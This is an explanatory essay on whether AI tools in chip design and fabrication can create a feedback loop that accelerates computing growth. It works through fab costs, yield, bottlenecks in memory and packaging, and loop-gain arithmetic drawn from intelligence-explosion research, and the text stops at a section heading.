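# Can AI Speed Up Chip Production Enough to Feed Its Own Growth?

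## How chips are made and where AI could feed back

AI runs on specialised computer chips, and the companies that design and manufacture those chips use AI to do it, for instance to lay out circuits or spot defects. Better and more plentiful chips then run more AI. People who study this feedback loop disagree about its strength. Some expect a modest fall in costs that soon runs out, while others think computing power could one day grow at an ever faster rate.

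Suppose AI tools cut the cost of making a chip by 3 percent. The same budget buys about 3 percent more chips, those chips run more AI, and some of that AI helps find the next saving. This feedback loop accelerates if each saving leads to a larger one, but if the savings shrink each time, chips end up only a few percent cheaper. Which happens depends a good deal on which stage of chipmaking the saving comes from.

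### From design to data centre

An AI chip starts as a design at a company such as Nvidia or AMD. Both are "fabless", meaning they own no factories and pay a contract manufacturer, called a foundry, to make their chips. TSMC of Taiwan is the foundry for the leading AI chips. A few firms, including Intel and Samsung, both design and manufacture chips, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. Engineers describe in code what the circuits should do, and design software turns that description into a plan for the chip's wires and its billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing.

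Each layer of that plan then needs a mask (also called a reticle), a plate that holds the layer's pattern. The machine that prints the pattern is essentially a projector, according to ASML, the Dutch company that builds such machines. Light passes through the mask, optics shrink the pattern and focus it onto the silicon, and the machine then shifts the silicon slightly and prints the next copy. At these sizes the print does not quite match the mask, so engineers deliberately distort the mask until the print is right. Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, says this "computational lithography" combines algorithms with measurements from machines and test wafers.

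The wafer is a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across, and the factory that processes it is called a fab. Robots carry the wafers between machines through air about 10,000 times cleaner than the air outside, because one speck of dust can ruin a chip. For each layer, the fab deposits a thin film and coats it with a light-sensitive material called resist. It exposes the resist through the mask, washes part of it away and etches the remaining pattern into the film. In places it also bombards the silicon with ions to change how well it conducts. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, which have to line up to within nanometres. ASML counts hundreds of steps and Li counts thousands, presumably because they define a step differently.

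The finest layers need an EUV machine, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML makes these machines. Older machines can print fine detail only by going over the same spot several times. Works in Progress' *How ASML took over the world* estimates that on a 7-nanometre process, one EUV cycle can replace three or four of these cycles. The industry labels its processes by such lengths, and "leading-edge" means about 7 nanometres and below. Current AI chips use processes labelled 3 to 5 nanometres, though OECD's *The chip landscape* cautions that the label is a very rough proxy for how advanced a fab is.

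Yield is the share of chips on a finished wafer that work. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates chip production, puts the price of a 3-nanometre wafer at about $20,000 and its output at dozens of usable AI dies (a die is the bare silicon chip before packaging). The fab spends nearly the same on the wafer whether 40 or 45 dies work, so the extra five add almost nothing to its costs.

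A working die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging to become an AI chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM, which consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor very quickly. Advanced packaging connects the processor and memory more densely than ordinary packaging can. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, they sit side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer. A packaging failure is expensive because it can ruin both a good die and the memory already attached to it. The packaged chip then goes into a server in a data centre, which must supply networking, cooling and power.

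Five to seven months is a fair guess for the time from blank wafer to finished AI chip, excluding any time spent building a fab or changing its machines. The electronics trade association ECIA gives manufacturing times from 12 weeks on average to more than six months, and ASML gives up to four months. Epoch AI allows one to four weeks for testing the wafer and cutting it up, then about eight more for packaging, assembly and final tests.

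Many of these stages already use computing. Semiconductor Engineering's *Powering Efficiency* cites Nvidia's list, which includes lithography, inspection and circuit simulation. Nvidia also claims that its libraries speed up TCAD, software that simulates how transistors form and behave, by 20 to 100 times. This figure comes from the vendor and covers only one kind of program. Faster simulation also doesn't shorten the months an engineer waits for the wafer.

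### Four meanings of "more output"

When people talk of AI raising semiconductor output they may mean that chips get cheaper to make, that fabs process more wafers, that more of the chips on each wafer work, or that each chip computes more. The last three multiply together:

*computing power produced in a year = wafers × working chips per wafer × computing power per chip*

A 3 percent rise in any one factor raises the product by 3 percent if the others stay the same. The formula does not include cost, so a saving adds computing power only if someone spends it on more or better chips and manufacturers have the capacity to make them.

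A saving at the factory also may not reach the buyer. Fortune (2026) attributed rising chip costs mainly to excessive demand, and in such a market a manufacturer whose costs fall by 3 percent has little reason to lower its prices. The manufacturer may keep the saving as profit, which can pay for expansion, though more slowly and less directly. Fortune (2025) also reported that chips have been getting more expensive to make, so a 3 percent saving might only slow the rise in costs.

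It also matters which part of the chip an improvement affects. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies (the processors). Packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory became the bottleneck during 2025. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

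A 3 percent better yield on logic wafers in late 2025 would probably have added very few AI chips, because nearly all the memory to go with them was taken. It would also have cut the component bill by only about 0.4 percent, since logic dies make up 13 to 14 percent of what the four designers spend on components, against 63 percent for memory at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's figures. The balance may shift, because Epoch AI expects leading-edge logic to become scarcer as the next generation of AI chips moves to the 3-nanometre process. Still, counting only wafers will give a wrong estimate of how many AI chips the world can make. The OECD likewise considers comparisons of wafer capacity alone increasingly inadequate now that packaging matters so much.

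Computing power per chip is also hard to measure. The usual measure is price-performance, the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a paper on the next decade of AI hardware, argues that peak operations per second is not a sufficient measure and prefers measures of the whole system, such as useful work per unit of energy. Raising a chip's peak speed by 3 percent doesn't help while the chip is waiting for data from memory.

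### Three loops, two of them about chips

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of the Oxford research institute Forethought, sorts the ways AI could speed up its own progress into three loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data that developers use to build the next AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of firms like Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the better chips run more and better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do everything from mining the raw materials to building and running the fabs, and the added chips run more AI, which designs better robots.

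| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delays in one turn | Rough odds that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | Training a new model: about 3 months | 50% |
| Chip technology | Research and design across the chip industry | Fitting new technology into fabs: months; printing a stock of new chips: many months | 65% |
| Chip production | All labour of building and running fabs | Building new fabs: years | 80% |

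The odds apply to each loop separately, once AI does all of the work in the middle column, and exclude regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. Davidson and colleagues call them very rough. They are judgements supported by some historical data, not forecasts of how AI tools will affect chip output in the next few years.

The software loop needs no additional chips, so chip output matters directly only to the other two loops. The software loop still affects chip production indirectly, because better software makes the AI that works on chips more capable.

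The two chip loops differ mainly in that one produces better chips and the other produces more of them, but yield improvements are hard to classify. A process improvement that lets the same fab turn out more working chips raises quantity, yet it comes from research and needs no new building. Davidson and colleagues put it under chip technology. That seems right here, because the practical difference between the loops is how long one cycle takes.

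Even within chip technology, the delays differ a lot. A fab can often start printing a new design within weeks, but an improvement to ASML's machines has no effect until ASML builds the new machines and a fab installs them. A new design also matters only once fabs have printed it in large numbers. If Nvidia's AI chip revenue, which had been doubling about every 12 months, is a fair guide to volume, the industry needs roughly a year to print as many new chips as already exist.

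### A bonus or an explosion

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an online essay, illustrates the case for a modest bonus with a company that spends $10 million a year making widgets. The company spends $5 million on research that makes its process 3 percent more efficient, which saves $300,000 a year. At that rate, the research takes over 16 years to pay for itself and cannot finance a second, larger round.

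The calculation depends heavily on scale, though. The four big designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Saving 3 percent of that would be worth nearly $1.6 billion a year, enough to recover a $1 billion research bill in about eight months. An industry of this size can afford to pursue small savings. But the next 3 percent may not be as easy to find, and this is the stronger part of the essay's argument. Better chips have long run better chip design tools without causing runaway progress, because each improvement made the next one harder.

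Fabs have a similar history. By the late 1980s they had software that made decisions with little human involvement, and in the 1990s automated controls passed information between machines to raise yields, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. Other industries have also had small feedback loops. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier that helped research into photocopiers, though that loop ended almost immediately.

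Those who expect more do not deny this, but they argue that AI could take over more of the work than a photocopier or a design tool can. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that as AI replaces people on a growing share of software research tasks, each advance speeds up a larger part of the next one. Davidson and colleagues extend the idea to hardware. On their reading, each doubling of research effort on chips has in the past more than doubled price-performance. For production, they argue that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and that output more than doubles if the robots also improve robot technology. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* adds a financial loop: more chips run more AI workers, who earn more revenue, which buys more chips. The article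 allows five to twenty years for such loops to take effect.

Part of the disagreement arises because the two sides describe different cases. The widget company has a tool that helps a little, while Davidson and colleagues write about a world in which AI does all the research or all the factory work. Both could be right about their own case. Also, when the essay was written, its author believed that AI did only routine coding in AI research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code by May 2026. Chip design has no comparable record yet. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on hardware development, credits AI agents with progress in generating, repairing and checking designs, but lists successful delivery of working silicon as not yet established.

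The physical side remains in dispute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes sceptics who expect progress to stall on the physical processes of hardware research and manufacturing. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software partly because hardware gains depend on "years-long manufacturing and construction cycles". Davidson and colleagues accept the delays but expect AI to shorten them. In the slowest of their three scenarios, the chip loops begin at about the pace of progress of 2020 to 2024 and become extremely fast only later. Savings of a few percent in today's fabs would therefore be about as consistent with that scenario as with a loop that will die out.

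## When a feedback loop compounds and when it dies out

Whether a 3 percent saving grows or fades depends on how big a further saving it causes and how long that takes. Simple arithmetic gives rough numbers for both.

### The loop gain

Suppose a company spends a fixed sum on chips each year and the cost of a chip falls by a fraction s. Each chip now costs 1 − s of the old price, so the same money buys 1/(1 − s) times as many:

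*increase in chips = 1/(1 − s) − 1*

For a saving of 3 percent, this comes to 3.1 percent more chips. Halving the cost would double the number.

The extra chips run more AI, some of that AI works on chipmaking, and the cost falls again. Call the first increase in chips x. If one full turn of the loop adds a further increase of g times x, then g is the loop gain. The next turn adds g² times x, because each increase causes the next in the same proportion. As long as the increases are small, they add up to

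*x + gx + g²x + g³x + … = x / (1 − g), if g is below 1*

A loop gain of 0.5 doubles the first increase, and a loop gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At exactly 1, each turn of the loop adds as much as the one before, and above 1 it adds more, so the total grows without limit in both cases. The formula leaves out the physical limits that real chips would run into at some point.

Here is a made-up example of how to work out g. Suppose a hundredfold rise in the AI effort that goes into chipmaking cuts the cost of chips by 5 percent. A hundredfold rise is about 6.6 doublings, while a 5 percent cut in cost raises the number of chips per dollar by only 0.07 of a doubling. Dividing one by the other gives the loop gain, and logarithms do the same job:

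*g = ln(1/0.95) / ln(100) ≈ 0.011*

Feedback then adds about 1 percent to the first gain, so 3.1 percent more chips becomes 3.13 percent. For g to reach 1, each doubling of AI effort would have to double the number of chips per dollar, so the hundredfold rise in effort would have to cut costs by 99 percent instead of 5.

| Cost cut from a hundredfold rise in AI effort (hypothetical) | Loop gain | Feedback multiplies the first gain by |
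|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.011 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 98% | 0.85 | 6.6 |
| 99% | 1 | no limit |

The table assumes that each doubling of effort saves as much as the last, which may well be wrong. But even if the first doubling produced the entire 5 percent saving, g would start at only 0.07 and then drop to zero.

A small saving does not always mean the loop is weak, though. If only 10 percent more AI effort had produced the 5 percent saving, g would be 0.54. So we can't learn much about the loop from a measured saving in a fab without also knowing how much AI effort it took.

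### From one saving to the next

The calculation so far skips several steps. Someone has to spend the saving on more chips, the equipment to make those chips has to be available, and some of the added chips have to go to AI that works on chipmaking. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. The loop gain is the product of these elasticities.

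Suppose manufacturers keep half of every saving as profit, and AI work on chipmaking grows only half as fast as the supply of chips. Each step then has an elasticity of 0.5, and together they cut the loop gain to a quarter. To bring the gain back to 1, doubling AI work would have to multiply chips per dollar by 16.

If a manufacturer keeps all of a saving as profit, the feedback loop does not close unless the manufacturer later invests that profit in capacity. A shortage of memory, packaging or fabs also prevents the loop from closing. Cheaper chips may strengthen the loop by persuading buyers to spend more in total, in which case the elasticity of that step would be above 1.

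AI work on chipmaking can grow with the world's supply of chips even if it uses only a small share of them. If it stays at 1 percent of all AI computing power, 3 percent more computing power brings 3 percent more AI work on chipmaking. The loop weakens if that share falls because the added chips go disproportionately to other uses, such as chatbots or video.

The effect also takes time to build up, because AI runs on all the chips in service, not just this year's. If a year's production is about as large as the existing stock, raising production by 3.1 percent raises the stock by only about 1.5 percent in the first year. The rest of the increase comes over several more years.

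### When knowledge accumulates

A tool that tunes a machine produces a one-time saving that lasts as long as the tool runs, whereas each year of research adds to what engineers already know. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) therefore counts research input cumulatively, with 200 people working for a year providing twice the input of 100 people over the same period. The returns to research, r, are the number of times the technology doubles when this cumulative input doubles.

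In their illustration, 200 units of input produce 20 units of output. People reinvest a tenth of the output, or 2 units, so the input grows by 1 percent. Once the input reaches 400 units, 1 percent growth takes 4 units of reinvestment, which requires 40 units of output. Growth slows to 0.75 percent if output has only reached 30, and speeds up to 1.25 percent if it has reached 50.

Progress therefore accelerates when r is above 1, provided that the output becomes new input. If AI does all the research and the amount of AI grows in step with the technology, the loop gain is r. If part of the gain is lost at the steps described above, the loop gain is smaller than r.

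Davidson and colleagues give human population as an example of a loop with r above 1. More people grew more food and had more ideas about how to farm. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Davidson and colleagues don't expect any loop to continue like this forever. As a loop approaches a physical limit, r drops below 1 and growth slows, so the full curve is S-shaped.

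When r is below 1, progress from accumulating research slows down but does not stop. If r is 0.5 and AI does all the research, the technology improves by the same absolute amount each year, so a growth rate of 10 percent a year falls to 5 percent by the time the technology is twice as good. "Dying out" is a little misleading here, because progress continues but does not accelerate.

### Adding up several loops

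Chips and AI software improve at the same time, and each helps the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for such cases: multiply the elasticities along each loop, then add the products. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates even when outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers, stay the same. If it is exactly 1, growth is steady, and below 1 it slows.

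The baseline model of AI algorithms has two loops. Existing algorithms directly affect the search for new ones, since old ideas can either help researchers or leave them with fewer ideas to find. Better algorithms also make AI more capable, which lets it do more of the research. In traditional industries, including semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below 1, so they need more and more research effort to keep up a steady pace of progress.

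That finding doesn't rule out acceleration in chips. Suppose 1 percent better technology directly raises the yearly flow of improvements by 0.5 percent, and 1 percent more research effort raises it by 0.8 percent. With a fixed number of human researchers, 1 percent better technology raises the flow by only 0.5 percent, and progress slows. If AI does the research and its effort grows in step with the technology, the same gain raises the flow by 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 percent, and progress accelerates. The returns to research in this example are 0.8/(1 − 0.5) = 1.6, which is also above 1. These numbers are invented and are not estimates for real hardware research.

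Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the real total is to 1 for algorithms. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They put the returns to research at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. By their figures, tripling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 7 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to make research about three times as productive, or roughly 15 percent more productive per point.

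Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual effect is about 9 percent per point. They base this on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude, the company's AI model, made them four times as productive. They spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. The fourfold figure would give a loop gain of a little under 0.6, but they think the figure is very likely too high.

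So the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself over that period, but the margin is not very reassuring. The 9 percent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been rising. They also admit they have almost no direct evidence on how much a gain in capability adds to research effort. An error of a factor of two in any input could reverse the conclusion that the loop was too weak.

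The estimate also covers only algorithms and holds computing power fixed, so it leaves out the effect of cheaper or more plentiful chips. Cunningham and colleagues outline other loops that would add to the total, in which more capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data. If the estimate of a little under 0.6 for the algorithm loop is right, the others would have to contribute a little over 0.4 to push the total past 1. The researchers leave estimating that condition to future work, along with a model in which hardware has its own research sector.

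Chip output could matter even to the algorithm loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly helped training runs that use a great deal of computing power. In the extreme case, better algorithms stop helping once there is too little computing power to use them, and the algorithm loop would then stall unless the supply of chips kept growing.

Davidson and colleagues combine loops more simply, by adding their values of r. This makes sense because the gains multiply: AI that is twice as efficient, running on twice as much computing power, does four times the work. If software research and chip research each had an r of 0.6, either would slow down by itself, but together they would reach 1.2 and accelerate. However, Davidson and colleagues warn that the values are likely to be high or low together. If extra intelligence doesn't help much with research, perhaps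 because experiments are the real constraint, every loop is weaker than it looks.

A loop can also be strong for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" where AI is much better at improving one part of a system than the others. One cause is a low ceiling on improvement. If a piece of software uses 50 percent of a chip's potential speed, optimizing it can at most double its speed. Similarly, a fab where 80 percent of the chips already work can raise its output by at most a quarter by improving yield.

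The other cause is that the parts AI does not improve come to dominate. For example, if AI made logic dies free, the big chip designers' component bill would fall by only 13 to 14 percent, and further progress on logic dies would save nothing.

### Fast growth without feedback

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a closely related threshold by another route. Burtsev defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like the one epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects:

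*reproduction number = transmitted fraction × recursive gain / frontier hardening*

Recursive gain is how much an advance in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research. The transmitted fraction is the share of this gain that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next AI system. Frontier hardening is how much harder each advance makes the next one. Suppose an advance could raise research productivity by 6 percent, half of that gain reaches the next system, and further progress becomes 4 percent harder. The reproduction number is then 3 percent divided by 4 percent, or 3/4. Because this is below 1, the effect of the advance fades from one development cycle to the next.

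The threshold is 1 again, but the question is slightly different. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether overall growth would speed up if outside inputs stayed the same, while Burtsev asks whether a small extra improvement grows or shrinks as it passes through successive generations of AI.

In Burtsev's basic model, spending more on research doesn't change the reproduction number, because extra money and staff bring both improvements and harder problems sooner. Progress can therefore be very fast with a reproduction number below 1, while a loop slightly above 1 may at first be too slow for anyone to notice.

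AI chip revenue is doubling every year, but that growth could be entirely due to customers spending more, so it doesn't show that AI is speeding up its own supply of chips. Showing that would require measuring what AI contributes to chipmaking and whether that contribution leads to a larger one.

Feedback with a reproduction number below 1 can still make a difference over a long period. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the number stays below 1 throughout, yet feedback cuts the time to reach a very high level of capability from 96 years to 74. Burtsev chose the scenario's numbers to illustrate the model, and the most important ones have not been directly estimated, so the 22-year reduction is not a forecast.

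Burtsev also shows that a group of organisations can have a combined reproduction number above 1 even when none of them does alone. If two firms each have an internal reproduction number of 0.6, and each also passes improvements worth 0.5 to the other, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1. Burtsev has AI laboratories and countries in mind, but the chip industry is similarly divided among designers, foundries and toolmakers. If the same reasoning applies there, a study of AI's benefits inside TSMC alone could underestimate the strength of the loop, because some of the benefit would appear at Nvidia or ASML.

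Delay limits how quickly an extra improvement can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of half a year, which Burtsev assumes for AI research, the improvement can become at most 2.25 times as large in a year (1.5 × 1.5). With the same reproduction number and a three-year delay, it can grow by at most 14 percent a year. More research effort cannot raise this limit without shortening the delay or increasing the reproduction number.

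### How long one turn takes

A loop that doubles output every three years grows by 26 percent a year, since 1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 is about 2. A loop that adds only 10 percent every three months grows faster, by 46 percent a year, because it repeats twelve times as often.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one turn the generation time, by analogy with the spread of disease or population growth. The doubling time, by contrast, depends on both the length of a turn and the size of the improvement. A loop that doubles its input in a one-second turn has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in a two-second turn, but its generation time is half as long.

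Ord retells a simple model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Suppose the speed of computers doubles in two years, and AI then takes over the research that keeps this trend going. The AI researchers now run on computers that are twice as fast, so they need only one year to achieve the next doubling. The one after that takes half a year, then a quarter, and so on:

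*2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years*

In the model, infinitely many doublings occur within four years. Mathematicians call the end of that period a singularity, meaning that the quantity passes every finite level before then.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec assumes that each equal addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, speed follows the curve 1/(1 − t) and becomes infinite at t = 1.

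Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reduces the matter to one equation, in which a quantity x grows at a rate equal to x raised to some power:

*dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), which gives x = (n/(n − t))^n*

An exponent of exactly 1 gives ordinary exponential growth. Anything above 1 gives a singularity, at time t = n. With an exponent of 2 it arrives at t = 1, with 1.1 at t = 10 and with 1.01 at t = 100. A loop only just past the threshold could therefore look like steady growth for a very long time. (Ord uses the letter r for this exponent, which is not the r of Davidson and colleagues. If AI does all the research, their r of 2 corresponds to an exponent of 1.5.)

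Equations like these treat feedback as continuous, as if every tiny improvement went to work immediately. Ord points out that real feedback comes in steps. Someone has to design, make and install a better chip before it can help design the next one. If each step takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount, so the total is also finite, which rules out a singularity no matter how large the improvements are.

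Even if a loop's generation time shrinks towards zero, the loop may not fit infinitely many turns into a finite time. If successive turns take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total time grows without limit. If they take 1 year, ¼, ⅑, 1/16 and so on, all of them fit into less than 20 months. Ord considers it highly unlikely that any real loop could shorten its turns all the way to zero.

None of this rules out very fast growth. If no doubling in Solomonoff's model can take less than half a year, about how long it takes to turn a blank wafer into a finished AI chip, the doublings take two years, one year, and then half a year each. This limit prevents a singularity, but after three years computers still become four times as fast every year.

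Growth can keep accelerating even with a fixed generation time, if the steps get larger. Suppose each generation takes one year and multiplies computing power by 2, then by 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. After five years the total increase is about two billionfold. Nothing like this is plausible for chips, which would reach physical limits long before then, but it shows that a lower limit on generation time doesn't guarantee slow progress.

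Ord thinks the more likely course has several phases. Progress starts at the pace human researchers can manage, accelerates as AI takes over the work and shortens the generation time, holds at a fast but steady rate once that time can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. On this view, a loop gain above 1 today is evidence for an explosion but doesn't settle the outcome, which depends just as much on how far the generation time can fall.

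### The lags in the chip loops

Davidson and colleagues give rough delays for whole loops, from about three months for software to years for new fabs, but parts of each loop run faster or slower. Improvements that developers add to a model after its main training take much less than three months. In chip technology, basic materials science can take a very long time to reach a fab. Ord estimates that designing a successor to EUV lithography would take decades.

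Davidson and colleagues argue, for two reasons, that the slowest part doesn't set the pace of the whole loop. AI will probably take over the quick parts first, and progress there can help shorten the slow ones. They also think that the slowest parts often contribute little. In their view, chip design and ASML's research drive more of the progress in chips than basic materials science does.

The same reasoning applies to the roughly one year it takes to produce as many new chips as already exist. An AI company can train a better model before the world's stock of chips doubles if a larger share of the new chips goes to its biggest training runs. This shortens one turn of the feedback loop, but it can't be repeated indefinitely because the share can't rise above 100 percent.

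Faster design tools can't shorten manufacturing. If design takes six months and manufacturing takes another six, making design instantaneous only halves the time per generation. Any further gain has to come from faster manufacturing or from larger improvements in each generation.

Short delays don't help a loop whose gains fade, either. If the loop that adds 10 percent in its first three months has a loop gain of 0.8, it adds 8 percent in the next three months, then 6.4 percent, and only about 60 percent in total. A loop that takes three years to double output, but has a loop gain of 1, overtakes it by the end of those three years and then doubles output again.

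## What AI tools save in chip factories

A leading-edge fab spends most of its money on machines, and it pays for them whether they run well or badly. AI can therefore help most by getting more working chips out of equipment the fab already owns. It can also save on wages and chemicals, but those bills are smaller.

### What a wafer costs

In a new fab, equipment makes up "well over two-thirds" of the cost of a wafer and labour less than 2 percent, according to TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025). These shares come from TechInsights' cost model, which compares hypothetical new fabs in Arizona and Taiwan. Hutcheson (2025) points out in *US/Taiwan cost differences, Trump's Tariff Day impact* that an older fab can produce wafers far more cheaply because its owner has already written off much of the equipment.

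TSMC's accounts for the first half of 2026 show what a real mix of new and old fabs costs. They cover the whole company, including packaging and older processes, but processes of 7 nanometres and below brought in about three quarters of its wafer revenue. Producing everything it sold cost TSMC NT$793 billion (New Taiwan dollars). The largest part of that was depreciation, the charge that spreads the price of machines and buildings over their useful life.

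If AI removes a fifth of an item that makes up a tenth of the total, the total falls by only 2 percent. The last column shows the same calculation using each item's actual share of TSMC's total.

| Cost item | Share of TSMC's production cost | How AI could lower it | Fall in total cost if AI removes a fifth of the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | 42% | More wafers from each machine | 8.5% |
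| Pay and benefits | 19% | Less work per wafer | 3.8% |
| Materials, energy, maintenance and everything else | 39% | Less waste, fewer breakdowns | 7.8% |

Raw materials seem to be a small part of the last row. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC lists NT$106 billion in purchases from materials suppliers, about 7 percent of the NT$1,528 billion it spent on production that year. Cutting those purchases by a fifth would lower production costs by 1.4 percent.

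The 19 percent for pay seems hard to reconcile with TechInsights' figure of under 2 percent. Bonuses probably explain part of the gap. TSMC's profit-sharing payments to staff came to NT$70 billion in the half-year, more than a quarter of its spending on employees. Its production payroll rose by 41 percent from a year earlier, while depreciation hardly changed. A tool that saves an engineer an hour a day doesn't reduce a bonus that depends on profits, so AI can save less than the table suggests.

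BCG, a consultancy, estimated in 2023 that building a 2-nanometre fab and running it for ten years would cost $35 billion to $43 billion. It expected spending on materials, maintenance and utilities to rise with each generation, since newer chips need more layers and process steps. It expected labour costs to stay fairly stable because leading-edge fabs are already highly automated.

Depreciation differs from the other items because the fab has already bought the machines. It can lower depreciation per wafer only by processing more wafers on the same machines, and lowering it by a fifth takes 25 percent more wafers. The machines also keep getting more expensive. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion for TSMC's 5-nanometre process and costs $28 billion to $30 billion for its newest ones.

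If a fab runs at full capacity for five years, it processes 3 million wafers. Spreading that cost over those wafers raises the capital cost per wafer from about $5,300 to between $9,300 and $10,000. An AI tool that got 5 percent more wafers out of the newest fab would save roughly $460 per wafer, which offsets only about a tenth of the increase.

### Inspection, measurement and control

Fabs inspect wafers for defects throughout production, using cameras, microscopes and electron microscopes. A model trained on labelled images sorts each defect by type, which helps engineers trace it to the machine that caused it. According to McKinsey's *Scaling AI in the sector that enables it* (undated, but apparently from about 2021), such systems are at least as accurate as human inspectors, who at the time still examined many of the images. The benefit comes from fixing the machine before more wafers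 go through it, since spotting a defect rarely saves the chip that has it.

Physical measurement is slow, so fabs usually measure only a sample of wafers. Virtual metrology uses a model to estimate the rest. The model predicts a result, such as the thickness of a film, from the processing machine's sensor readings, such as temperature or electric current. Engineers get an estimate for every wafer and can send the doubtful ones for a real measurement. But the model learned from past measurements, so the fab has to keep checking it as the machine ages.

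Process control uses such data to adjust the machine. McKinsey gives the example of etching, where fabs commonly set one fixed time for every wafer even though some need less. A model can predict the right time for each wafer from live sensor readings and measurements at earlier steps. This frees the machine sooner when a wafer needs less time, and more accurate timing also damages fewer chips.

None of this is new in principle, and one early case came close to an experiment on whole factories. When AMD still made its own chips, it put automated control into a fab in Austin, while its head of manufacturing kept computers out of another fab. Hutcheson (2025), in *AI in the Semiconductor Industry*, calls this "a perfect A:B test". Austin eventually produced more than all of AMD's Silicon Valley fabs combined, and AMD closed the Silicon Valley fabs.

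Calling the comparison "perfect" overstates it, since two fabs rarely differ in only one way and Hutcheson's account has no yield figures. Still, the case suggests that automated control can make a big difference to a fab that has none. Today's leading fabs have had it for decades, so new AI tools can add only what the older software doesn't already do.

TSMC uses AI for tasks including yield analysis, process control, virtual metrology, defect inspection and detecting equipment failures, according to its annual report. It is also introducing generative AI to help engineers analyse process variations. The company claims "remarkable results" in yield and quality but gives no numbers. The report is good evidence that TSMC finds the tools worth using, but it doesn't show how much they save.

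### Keeping the machines busy

An idle machine costs almost as much as a working one. Predictive maintenance is meant to prevent breakdowns by detecting early signs of wear. A model compares current sensor readings with those that came before past failures, so technicians can replace a part during a planned stop. Hutcheson mentions systems that monitor machines for the sounds that precede a failure.

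AI can also help after a breakdown, when staff have to find the cause and check that the repaired machine won't spoil wafers. McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* claims that automating these checks cuts downtime by 30 percent on average, or about 15 hours per failure. The effect on output depends on how often machines fail. If failures take up 5 percent of a machine's time, cutting that downtime by 30 percent leaves the machine running 96.5 percent of the time instead of 95, a 1.6 percent gain in running time.

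The same article describes chatbots that find the right passage in a maintenance manual or in the records of earlier repairs. McKinsey estimates that the chatbots save technicians up to 20 percent of their time and lower the cash cost of each mask layer by up to 3 percent. Cash cost normally leaves out depreciation, so if equipment makes up two-thirds of a wafer's cost, a 3 percent saving on the rest is 1 percent of the total.

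Scheduling is harder in a fab than in most factories because a wafer returns to the same types of machine repeatedly as its layers build up. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. Its dispatching software assigns each batch to its next machine based on the state of the machines and the work already waiting. TSMC has built AI into this system and reports that it now computes faster and covers more of the scheduling, but gives no figure for extra wafers or shorter waits.

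Better scheduling or maintenance raises a fab's output only if it gets more out of the machines that limit production. If the EUV machines are already busy around the clock, a 10 percent faster etching machine just lengthens the queue in front of them. Gains claimed for individual machines therefore may not apply to the whole fab. Scheduling can still reduce the time wafers spend waiting, so chips are finished sooner even when the fab produces no more of them.

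### Preparing masks

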